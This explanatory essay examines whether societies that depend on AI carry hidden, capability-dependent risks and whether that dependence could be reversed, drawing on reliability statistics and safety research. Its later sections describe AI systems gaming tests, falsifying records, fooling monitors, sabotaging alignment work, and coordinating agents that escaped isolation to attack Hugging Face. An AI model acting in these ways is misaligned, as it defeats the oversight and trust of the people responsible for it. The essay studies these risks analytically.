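# Hidden risks in societies that depend on AI, and whether that dependence could be reversed

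## The question and its parts

A society relies on artificial intelligence (AI) when it gives AI systems work that people or simpler machines used to do, and organizes its other activities around the results. Such reliance can go well for years. Researchers on AI risk, and more recently financial regulators, ask whether a serious danger could build up unnoticed during that time, and whether anyone could still stop relying on AI once the danger was discovered.

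In a hypothetical national payments network, the operator lets an AI system approve transfers, block suspected fraud and route money around technical faults. Over five years, fraud losses fall, payments clear faster and outages become rarer. The operator closes the office where two hundred people used to review doubtful payments by hand. Then the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one, which can write and run its own software and deal directly with other banks' AI systems. Nobody has seen the new model do anything wrong, but the five years of good results came from the old model, which could do neither. The two hundred reviewers have long since found other jobs.

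### Three claims that people run together

Anyone uneasy about that upgrade probably believes three things: that success can coexist with danger, that danger can arrive with a new capability, and that by then the dependence on AI may be hard to undo. Each of these can be true where the other two are false, even though together they sound like a single argument.

An AI system's apparent success can hide a danger even when the system has gained no new capability. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a lender that uses a credit-scoring model and whose applicants gradually change as it moves into a new market. The model still scores every application on time, and the availability monitors show no fault, but the scores fit the new applicants less and less well. If the lender kept its previous scoring method, it could switch back as soon as somebody noticed the problem.

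A new capability can also make a system dangerous even if its record hid nothing. If the old payments model was as harmless as it looked, the danger begins with the upgrade, and the record, though accurate, describes a different model. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give a general reason to expect this: useful abilities overlap with dangerous ones. A system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and one that understands what people want might learn to manipulate them. The overlap does not show that any particular upgrade will do harm. Even if one did, an operator that still had its reviewers could switch the new model off the same day.

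Reliance on an AI system can be hard to undo even when nothing is wrong with the system. Shelby treats trustworthiness and resilience as separate properties. A bank's AI system may be accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen while the bank has no rehearsed way to carry on if the outside supplier changes or withdraws the model. Modern economies depend on electricity in much the same way, and few people think that is a reason to give it up.

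The worst outcome for the payments network requires all three at once, so it is less likely than any of them alone. If, for illustration, there is a 20% chance that the upgrade brings a serious danger, a 50% chance that such a danger would give no usable warning, and a 50% chance that an operator without warning could not withdraw the model in time, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. If the operator kept enough staff and equipment to reduce the last probability to 10%, the total would fall to 1%, even if no one had learned whether the model is dangerous. This is the main reason to study reversibility, the practical ability to withdraw authority from AI systems while keeping essential services running, separately.

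Optimists can argue that a 50% chance of no warning is too high. Capabilities may grow step by step, developers test models before release, and a weaker model's small mistakes may let people correct a fault before a stronger model makes a large one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, and discusses whether the model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose. The 50% estimate is much too high if this kind of testing works, but it may be too low if models learn to recognise the tests and hide what they can do.

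### Dependence, autonomy, capability and apparent success

A service or institution depends on AI if it could not keep working acceptably after someone withdrew its AI systems. Counting users or hours of use therefore cannot establish whether it is dependent. A bank's staff may put a thousand questions a day to a chatbot but depend on it little, because they could look up the answers in a manual almost as fast. A payments network depends on its fraud filter if the operator is not allowed to release payments unchecked, even if the filter makes up only a hundredth of the network's software.

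"Acceptably" needs a standard, and British financial regulation has a usable one. Shelby explains that firms must identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the maximum duration or extent of disruption that is tolerable. If the payments network's tolerance is four hours, and a hastily assembled team could clear only a tenth of the traffic after two days, the network depends on its AI. It would no longer be dependent if the operator built an adequate fallback, a way for the service to continue without its AI component, perhaps at lower quality. Shelby adds that an AI system can fail by giving wrong answers on time. A tolerance measured in hours does not cover such failures, so the firm also has to decide beforehand how much error counts as failure.

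AI autonomy is the extent to which AI systems decide and act without a person approving each step. Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has allowed it. A highly capable model that only drafts advice for a manager has little autonomy, while a crude program that freezes bank cards by fixed rules has a lot of autonomy but little capability. In the payments case, the operator controls the system's autonomy, but the supplier's upgrade changes its capability, so existing permissions can allow more than the operator intended. For example, a model with permission to repair faults unsupervised might at first only be able to restart a server, but after an upgrade be able to rewrite the server's software.

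Apparent success means good results on everything being measured, whether or not the arrangement is safe. The success may be real, as it was when fraud losses on the payments network fell. But the operator did not measure how long the network could run without the model, and that time got shorter as the reviewers left.

### How far use had gone by late 2026

Most published figures measure use, which is very large. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29 by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December, more than 100 million ChatGPT users were paying for it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

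AI now writes most of the software at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September the share had passed 90%, according to the company's amended stock-market filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. The share is probably lower elsewhere, though nobody has measured it across the industry. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average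 of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

The figures for finance are older. Shelby cites a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, in which around three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI and another tenth planned to adopt it within three years. More than half of the uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but firms described only a small fraction as fully autonomous.

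It is harder to say how much of this amounts to dependence. Google found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), relaying Ars Technica, describes a similar result from a study of more than 700 software firms. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, significantly increased the amount of code that developers produced, but the firms shipped no more software than before. A firm that gains so little from its agents might lose little by giving them up, but this inference is weak because the firm may have reorganised its staff around the agents.

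Anthropic looks closer to dependence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a human four years. If staff lost Claude tomorrow, they would have to maintain a large amount of code that they had directed and reviewed but not written.

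On the other hand, Anthropic built its models with almost no AI-written code until early 2025, which is recent enough for many engineers to remember how. The company might well keep running if it returned to its 2024 pace. But it might not be working acceptably if its rivals kept moving at the new pace, so the standard in the definition can shift even when a firm's own abilities stay the same.

### Four kinds of hidden danger

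A capability-dependent danger is a flaw that causes no harm until the system becomes capable enough. *For example, the payments model has always favoured whatever raises its performance score, but only the upgraded version can raise the score by falsifying the fraud records.* Grey and Segerie discuss a more sinister variety, the "treacherous turn", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during training but acts on different ones after deployment, once it is capable enough. The payments example requires no such plan, only a crude preference for high scores. That gives some hope, because a weaker model with the same preference may make clumsy attempts that somebody catches.

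Other weaknesses are unrelated to upgrades and appear only under stress or when many systems fail together. *Ten banks use fraud filters built on one supplier's model, and a faulty update makes all ten block wages on the same payday.* This is correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong at once because they share a model, data, a supplier or an incentive. Each bank may have tested its own filter carefully, but Shelby points out that individual firms cannot see a shared dependency like this or remove it through their own controls. A brief outage at the supplier would reveal the dependency with little harm, if it came before the serious failure.

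Reliance can also do damage by itself through deskilling, the loss of human skill from lack of practice. *The last person who knows how to settle payments by hand retires in the fourth year, and no result changes, because the AI has been doing that work.* Grey and Segerie call the wider condition enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves. This can happen even if the AI system has no faults. The loss matters when people need to step in, because a fault that the old staff would have contained in an afternoon can become a long interruption.

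Finally, people may lose influence over an institution while every indicator improves. *The operator follows the model's recommendations on which customers to refuse, and after some years neither regulators nor customers can get a refusal changed, although complaints are down and payments clear faster than ever.* When this happens across a whole society, it is called gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Grey and Segerie class such losses as systemic risks, which arise from how AI fits into larger social and economic systems and do not require any single AI system to behave badly. Early warning is hardest to get for this kind of loss. An outage or a wave of blocked wages would at least bring complaints, but customers who no longer expect anyone to hear an appeal may stop making one.

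## What a record without disasters can prove

### The rule of three

Suppose the AI system on the payments network has decided 10,000 disputed transfers without a serious error. Its failure rate could still be above zero, since a system that averages one failure in 50,000 decisions has about an 82% chance of making 10,000 without one. But the operator can calculate how high the rate would have to be for such a record to be surprising.

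If the system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the others, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

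The 10,000 clean transfers therefore support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the error rate. A bound of one in a million would need about 3 million clean transfers, which a large network might process in a few days. A clean record quickly becomes strong evidence about small errors that could happen on any transfer.

A record without disasters is much weaker evidence about a collapse of the whole network than about failures of individual transfers, because the operator has to count months of operation rather than transfers. After 60 months without a collapse, the upper limit on the monthly chance of one, at the usual 95% standard, is about 3/60, or one in 20. Five clean years therefore cannot rule out a system that collapses every 20 months on average.

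American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. If engineers were already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than American drivers, 69 million miles would be enough.

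### How far testing can go

Civil aviation has a stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much failure-free testing would justify believing such a figure. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability assigned before seeing the evidence (the prior) and revises it according to how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

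For an observer with no prior view of the failure rate, the chance that a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without a failure therefore has to watch a billion such hours first, which is about 114,000 years.

A strong prior belief that a system is reliable shortens the failure-free record needed, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before the test starts. Such beliefs have been wrong before, even about expensively checked systems. According to Bishop and colleagues, the early Space Shuttle software had a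 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

Discarding prior knowledge also causes problems. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different ways of representing "no prior view" lead to conflicting advice, and that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in a later decision. The paper recommends being candid about what one knows.

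Bishop and colleagues instead ask an easier question, which is how much further a system can run before the risk of an accident passes an agreed limit. Suppose engineers are 90% sure before launch that a vehicle has no fault that could cause an accident. If they are wrong, the worst case is a fault of middling size, because a large one would probably have shown up already and a tiny one is unlikely to matter soon. Even then, a clean record supports about 94% confidence that the vehicle will have no accidents over a further period five times as long as the record.

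This gives a sensible way to introduce a new system, since each clean period justifies a longer one. It also limits how fast the operator can expand. If the number of vehicles grows steadily, the larger fleet covers the permitted distance sooner, and one clean year justifies only about another year and a half of operation. For a future a hundred times longer than the record, the method adds almost no confidence, so reaching 95% requires starting with about 95%.

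Bishop and colleagues consider the starting assumption plausible for simple safety systems in controlled places, such as a mine or a factory. They do not expect much prior confidence that cars on public roads, whose control software depends heavily on machine learning, are completely free of faults. Such confidence would be at least as hard to justify for a general-purpose AI model.

### A danger that leaves the record clean

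These calculations assume that a dangerous fault could have caused a failure at any time during the record. A capability-dependent danger breaks that assumption.

Suppose an engineer gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the payments model is safe only below some capability level, and 90% to the hypothesis that it is safe at every level. As long as the model stays below that level, a clean record is certain under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the probability of the first hypothesis stays at 10%, whether the model has been used ten thousand times or ten billion.

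The table compares this danger with ordinary faults. In each row, the engineer starts out believing that there is a 10% chance the fault exists and that without the fault the system would never fail.

| Suspected fault | Probability after 10,000 clean uses | After 1,000,000 clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 1,000 uses | 0.0005% | practically zero |
| Fails once in 10,000 uses | 3.9% | practically zero |
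| Fails once in 100,000 uses | 9.1% | 0.0005% |
| Fails only above a capability level not yet reached | 10% | 10% |

A skeptic can object that anyone can invent a hypothesis that no record could refute. For example, someone could suppose that a bridge will carry its first million vehicles safely and collapse under the next one. The earlier crossings are no evidence against this, but nobody would close the bridge because of it.

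Engineers give a tiny prior to the hypothesis that a sound bridge will fail at a particular count, because they know of no mechanism that would cause it. With AI there is at least a candidate mechanism, because a system able to write software could also be able to falsify records. Deciding whether that deserves a prior of 10% or 0.01% requires other evidence, such as experiments on how models' behavior changes as they become more capable. A clean record from below the capability level at which the failure would occur cannot change the prior. Clean use above that level would be evidence, but the operator can collect it only by taking the risk, which is where the argument about a first critical try starts.

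Even a modest doubt about a system's safety can account for nearly all of its estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a 90% chance of having a failure probability of one in ten million and a 10% chance of having one of one in a hundred. The average is about one in a thousand, ten thousand times worse than the more likely figure. Strigini adds that operation without surprises under strict monitoring is rightly reassuring. This holds if the feared failures could have happened during the monitored period.

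### When a new version replaces the old one

Sources disagree about how much of the old model's record an operator can apply to an upgrade. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They let the old record count if the assessor has a justified degree of confidence that the new version is no worse.

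Engineers can justify that confidence in several ways. They may have removed known defects and changed nothing else. They may have added an independent safety monitor that can only stop the system, so the new version should fail only where the old one would have too. Or they may have tested the system in harsher conditions than it will meet in service. Each argument leaves some doubt, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults and testers can misjudge which conditions are harsh.

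A capability upgrade fits none of these cases well. The new payments model can write and run software, so it can fail in ways the old one could not. Both models approve transfers, so the operator might reasonably carry over some of the record on that task. But there is no record of the system writing software, so n is zero and the rule of three gives no bound.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how reliable an assessor can expect a replacement to be when they are confident, but not certain, that it is no worse than the old system. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the replacement is no worse. In the worst case that fits those beliefs, the replacement's expected failure rate is 11%, because the assessor has not ruled out that it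 fails every time. If the replacement is then used 1,000 times without failing, the worst case falls to about 0.1%. A fairly short trial can therefore restore most of the lost confidence, if the trial resembles the work the new system will do.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that a seemingly cautious way to assess a new system can be too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start from the old system's range of possible failure rates and then update on the new system's tests. This can mislead the assessor because the improvement may have turned a terrible system that would have failed the tests into a mediocre one that will often pass them.

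Salako and colleagues found that a very long clean record for the old version can increase the amount of testing that the new version needs. Their assessor is fairly confident that the new version is an improvement but has not ruled out that it is bad precisely when the old one is excellent. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version is excellent, so this possibility weighs more heavily in the worst case. The result depends on very pessimistic assumptions, and a moderately long record for the old version usually helps. But it shows that a longer record for the old version cannot replace evidence about how the two versions are related.

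That evidence is hard to get for software. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that seems to lie between them. Even unchanged equipment can fail in new conditions. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance component that had worked well on Ariane 4, and it led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5.

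The supplier might instead point out that all its previous upgrades went well. Littlewood and Strigini show that if we start with no prior view of how often a development method succeeds, then after n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good upgrades, the next one therefore still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. The formula assumes that the next upgrade is the same kind of change as the previous ten.

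Researchers on driverless cars are still working on the problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use a vehicle's earlier operation to strengthen claims about a changed version when new data are scarce. These methods require either an assumption that the new version is an improvement or some prior confidence that the software has no faults. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of driving situation. This helps with trust earned on easy tasks, because a million miles on a dry motorway then count as little evidence of safety in snow.

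### When the measure of success is wrong

The rule of three bounds only the rate of failures that somebody notices. If the payments operator's monitors catch a tenth of serious errors, 10,000 uses with no recorded failure provide only as much evidence as 1,000 fully monitored uses, and the upper bound on the serious error rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the monitors catch none, even a long clean record puts no upper bound on that rate.

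Shelby calls it silent degradation when an AI system keeps responding on time but its answers get worse, as happened with the lender's credit model when the applicants changed. Suppose that model gives a group of new applicants a 2% chance of default when the true figure is 6%. The lender may not see the losses for a year or more, because borrowers take time to fall behind. The same degradation can happen without a change in applicants if an outside supplier alters the underlying model.

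Shelby regards this kind of partial failure as normal for AI systems, though it is fairly easy to catch. The lender can compare new applicants with those the model was built for, and predicted defaults with actual ones. If the model predicts a 2% default rate for 1,000 loans and 60 borrowers default instead of about 20, something is clearly wrong with the scores. The check works because the model has no control over whether a borrower pays.

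*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world that gradually loses such outside checks. In the story, companies and governments hand much of the economy to AI systems. People cannot follow the systems' work in detail, so they rely on other AI systems to audit it. When things occasionally go wrong, people respond sensibly by adding sensors, improving the audits and training the systems to avoid whatever the audits caught.

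This training rewards good readings, which a system can produce by doing its job well or by interfering with the measurement. For a long time, doing the job well is easier. Eventually the systems become capable enough to control what the automated monitors show, and the monitors continue to show good readings while people lose control of what is happening.

Christiano did not offer this story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than Christiano expected, each perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile of those expectations. The story is evidence that the mechanism is coherent, but it gives little indication of how probable the mechanism is.

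One objection is that people would notice empty shops or unpaid wages, whatever the monitors showed. Christiano gives a partial reply in a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He says that AI systems may know far more than any person about the fields they work in, and that people may also automate the work of understanding those fields. This reply is more convincing for things that few people experience directly, such as the security of a bank's software or the risks in its investments, than for food and wages. To guard against misleading monitors, a society could keep some measurements that no AI system collects or processes.

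### When near misses change the odds

Real AI systems rarely run for years without visible problems. They have outages, make absurd mistakes and sometimes do things nobody authorised. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, examined 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents between 2015 and 2025. Throughout the decade, a steady share involved people who had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. Societies therefore have much more evidence to learn from than the absence of a disaster. Aviation has used such information well. Bishop and colleagues note that airlines have had to report serious incidents for decades, and accident rates have fallen continuously over that time.

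This is a strong reply to the Bayesian example, in which the weaker model gave no sign of the danger. A weaker model with the same flaw might well give one. Suppose testers look for clumsy attempts by the old payments model to alter its own performance records, with an 80% chance of finding one if the model has the hidden flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly reporting one if it does not. If they report an attempt, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability of the flaw rises from 10% to 47%. If they find nothing, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, and the probability falls to about 2.4%, whereas the lack of any sign proved nothing when nobody was looking.

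The calculation depends on how likely the warning would be if the danger were real. If a flawed model can recognise the test and behaves well in 90% of cases, the absence of a warning is equally likely with or without the flaw, and the probability goes back to 10%. Unrelated incidents do not help either. A server outage is about as likely whether or not the model would falsify records, so a hundred well-handled outages are evidence only of the operator's skill in handling them.

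A few failures can even increase confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that, when tests may be related, confidence in a bound on the failure rate can rise towards certainty if some of the tests fail. This is probably because a thousand clean tests might amount to one test repeated a thousand times, whereas a mixture of passes and occasional failures suggests that the tests differ.

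That 2022 paper applies the idea to driverless cars. Some have already failed fatally, and the realistic goal is a car that is safe enough rather than perfect.

A falling number of near misses is harder to interpret. Developers of driverless cars count "disengagements", the occasions when a human driver takes over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that the trend in disengagements per mile is useful for planning but warns against using it to support safety claims. Takeovers could become rarer because the car has improved, or because the driver does not notice its remaining faults in time.

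Near misses also help if engineers repair what caused them. Bishop and colleagues cite a result that the total number of accidents over a system's life has a limit if each accident or near miss gives engineers some chance of removing the defect behind it. They caution that repairs to machine-learning systems may not steadily lower the failure rate, which could instead move up and down.

Even successful repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most trouble tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so near misses would have revealed few of those faults.

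A year without incidents can also follow a repair that only hid the problem. Suppose the payments operator catches the model falsifying a record and retrains it with a penalty for every falsification the auditors find. No problems come to light the following year. This would happen if the model had stopped falsifying records, but also if it now falsified only the ones that auditors never check. To tell which, the operator would need to inspect records that played no part in the retraining.

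## Dangers that appear only when a system can do more

A payments model that cannot write software cannot falsify the network's fraud records, even if training has given it a strong preference for high scores. The argument for capability-dependent danger has three premises: some harmful actions, like this one, are impossible or unrewarding for a weak system; good behavior in that weak state does not show how the system will behave once the action is possible; and some of the resulting harm cannot be undone. If all three are true, an upgrade is a reason to worry even after years of good results. Incidents and tests in 2026 provide evidence about each premise.

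### How the same preference becomes harmful

Some actions are possible for a system but not worthwhile. Suppose a false record adds 10 points to a model's score if nobody notices it and subtracts 100 if an auditor does. If auditors catch a fraction q of false records, the average gain from each is 10(1 − q) − 100q, which is positive only when q is below 1/11, or about 9%. A clumsy model that auditors catch half the time loses 45 points per false record on average, while a skilled one that they catch 5% of the time gains 4.5.

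Suppose training has taught two models to do whatever scores best, and only one is skilled enough to falsify records without being caught. That model will falsify them while the other keeps honest records, even though both have the same preferences. The operator could also cause the less skilled model to start falsifying records, without upgrading it, by cutting the audit team until it catches only one false record in twenty.

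Real training rarely makes the incentives this clear. A model may also keep honest records for better reasons, for example because it learned honest habits from its training data. But while the auditors are good, the records look the same whatever the model's reason.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the opening of *King Lear* to explain why it is hard to test how AI systems would behave once they had power (*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Cold Takes). Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him, and discovers their contempt only after he has lost the power to take the kingdom back. AI developers now have similar power, because they decide which systems to modify, shut down or release. If AI systems later run much of the economy with little supervision, people may lose that power, and Karnofsky sees no clean way to test beforehand what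 the systems would do then.

Even simple machines can be made to behave well only during tests. Volkswagen programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only in the laboratory, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on real roads and working out how the software produced misleading readings. Neither method is easy to apply to AI. Nobody can responsibly give a system a real chance to seize power to see whether it does, and the inner workings of a large model may be too hard to understand.

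Unlike Lear's daughters, who knew their father was judging them, the payments models don't need to be aware of being judged, because a change in what is rewarded is enough to change their behavior. Karnofsky also considers a middle case, in which training produces a system that is honest wherever an audit might catch it being dishonest. A society with frequent audits could use such a system safely for a long time if the audits continued and the system could not defeat them.

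One difficulty Karnofsky described has since become smaller. The AI systems of the time were not advanced enough to deceive or manipulate people in the ways that mattered, so he compared studying them to developing human medicine by studying laboratory mice. By 2026, as the incidents below show, some systems falsified records of their own actions, and researchers could study how and when this happened.

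### The first critical try

*AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), by institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the best-known case that some failures allow no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from designs that fail. But if an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone and its aims are wrong, nobody survives to correct the design, so developers have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

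Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn many kinds of things from weaker systems, but some problems may not appear at safe levels of capability, or may return after an early repair. For example, only a fairly capable system could deceive its operators by deliberately looking better behaved than it is. Yudkowsky argues that if we know nothing else about when this problem appears, we should guess that it comes about halfway through the sequence of problems that very advanced AI presents, so about half of them would first appear only after systems had begun to deceive.

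That estimate is a guess, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because nobody has a list of the problems. For early experiments to succeed, researchers would need to predict which problems are coming, produce them on purpose in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in stronger ones. The work could fail if they missed even one dangerous problem.

Yudkowsky also expects capability to rise quickly, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time. His only precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favored having many descendants, and for tens of thousands of years people's behavior roughly served that end. Then technology advanced quickly, and people used contraception. One precedent is weak support for a general rule, and developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect their results and change their methods.

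*AGI Ruin* also predicts that the current course would almost certainly kill everyone, but the three premises do not require an outcome that extreme. In the payments network, a failure would be irreversible enough if the new model copied itself to other banks' systems and the operator could never be sure of having removed every copy.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when people should fear a first critical try. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because the water could contain a deadly poison and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The engineers behind the moon landing learned enough from less dangerous work to be reasonably confident before they attempted it. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry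 is that AI developers may be unable to learn enough from safer work to have similar confidence.

Carlsmith defines the critical moment as the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all of humanity if they tried. A single system might have that ability, or a group might have it only by acting together. Carlsmith also considers systems that seize power at about the same time without coordinating, which is a form of correlated failure. Societies might prevent any single system from becoming that powerful by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist it. However, much of that resistance would probably come from other AI systems, such as those that guard networks or supervise AI workers, and these could join a group attempt. Carlsmith therefore thinks preventing AI systems from coordinating may be an important defense, at least while they are only somewhat more capable than people.

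People might not know when they were making the first upgrade that could fail irreversibly, and more such upgrades could follow. If each of ten upgrades carried an independent 2% risk of irreversible failure, the risk of at least one such failure would be about 18%.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), partly to answer critics who say that the phrase "first critical try" ignores learning from experiments. The essay's main examples are space probes. In 1982 NASA engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The engineers had built in a way to fix mistakes, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. NASA never regained contact.

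A society's plan to correct a faulty AI system by retraining it or switching it off could fail if the system can interfere with either.

Some of the essay's readers replied that a war also allows only one try, yet one side still wins. An AI system attempting to take over would also be making its first try. It could fail, and people might learn from the failure, though one commenter doubted that they would prevent further attempts for long. Another described the dispute as a matter of degree, because almost everyone agrees that developers learn something from weaker systems, and the question is how much of it still applies to stronger ones.

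### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a case where all three premises hold. It has two endings, the darker of which is called "race". A fictional American company builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps develop the next. One of them, Agent-4, does most of the company's AI research, including research on how to keep its successor under control. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging that work.

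A small committee of company leaders and government officials then must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. A Chinese rival is only months behind, so the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and the company retrains it until the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 performs superbly and gains the government's trust, and the government gives it more and more to run. By 2030 robots can maintain the economy without people, and the AI kills almost everyone.

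Each premise applies at a different point in the scenario. Agent-4 can corrupt its successor only because it has become good enough to do the research. Agent-5's excellent service is not evidence of what it will do when it no longer needs people. The harm becomes irreversible some time before anyone dies, probably when officials can no longer remove Agent-5 from the government and the army.

The danger in this scenario does produce warning signs. In the other ending, the committee has the same evidence but slows down, and researchers build a system they can supervise. The scenario is therefore as much about how competition affects the response to a warning as about whether a warning comes. People who hope to correct AI systems after early failures have to assume that those in charge will act on what they see, even if it means losing their lead.

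None of this is evidence that such events will happen, and a story with so many steps is less likely to come true than any single step in it. Later events also seem to confirm a vivid story, because readers remember the parts that match.

### Whether small failures come first

Optimists expect AI capability to grow in steps, with small, clumsy failures before large ones. The most informative test of this so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

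OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. It turned off some safeguards for the test and meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

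Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer would grade them. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in. One agent, quoted in a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

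The incident supports the premise that some harmful actions are beyond a weaker system. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent in isolation would have revealed little about what the group could do, because the added capability came from numbers and communication. The incident also bears on Carlsmith's proposed defense, because OpenAI had intended to keep these agents from coordinating and they coordinated anyway.

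There may have been some warning of the danger. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, notes that six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of an AI system cheating on a test involved a single agent that edited the test or opened an answer file. The July agents had a similar motive but far greater means. Anyone worried by the earlier cases could have predicted this kind of failure, though Cotra did not predict its size.

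There were also signs inside OpenAI, which said in a later presentation that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. Wijk and colleagues did not cover those earlier cases, so their report does not show whether OpenAI could have used them to prevent the attack.

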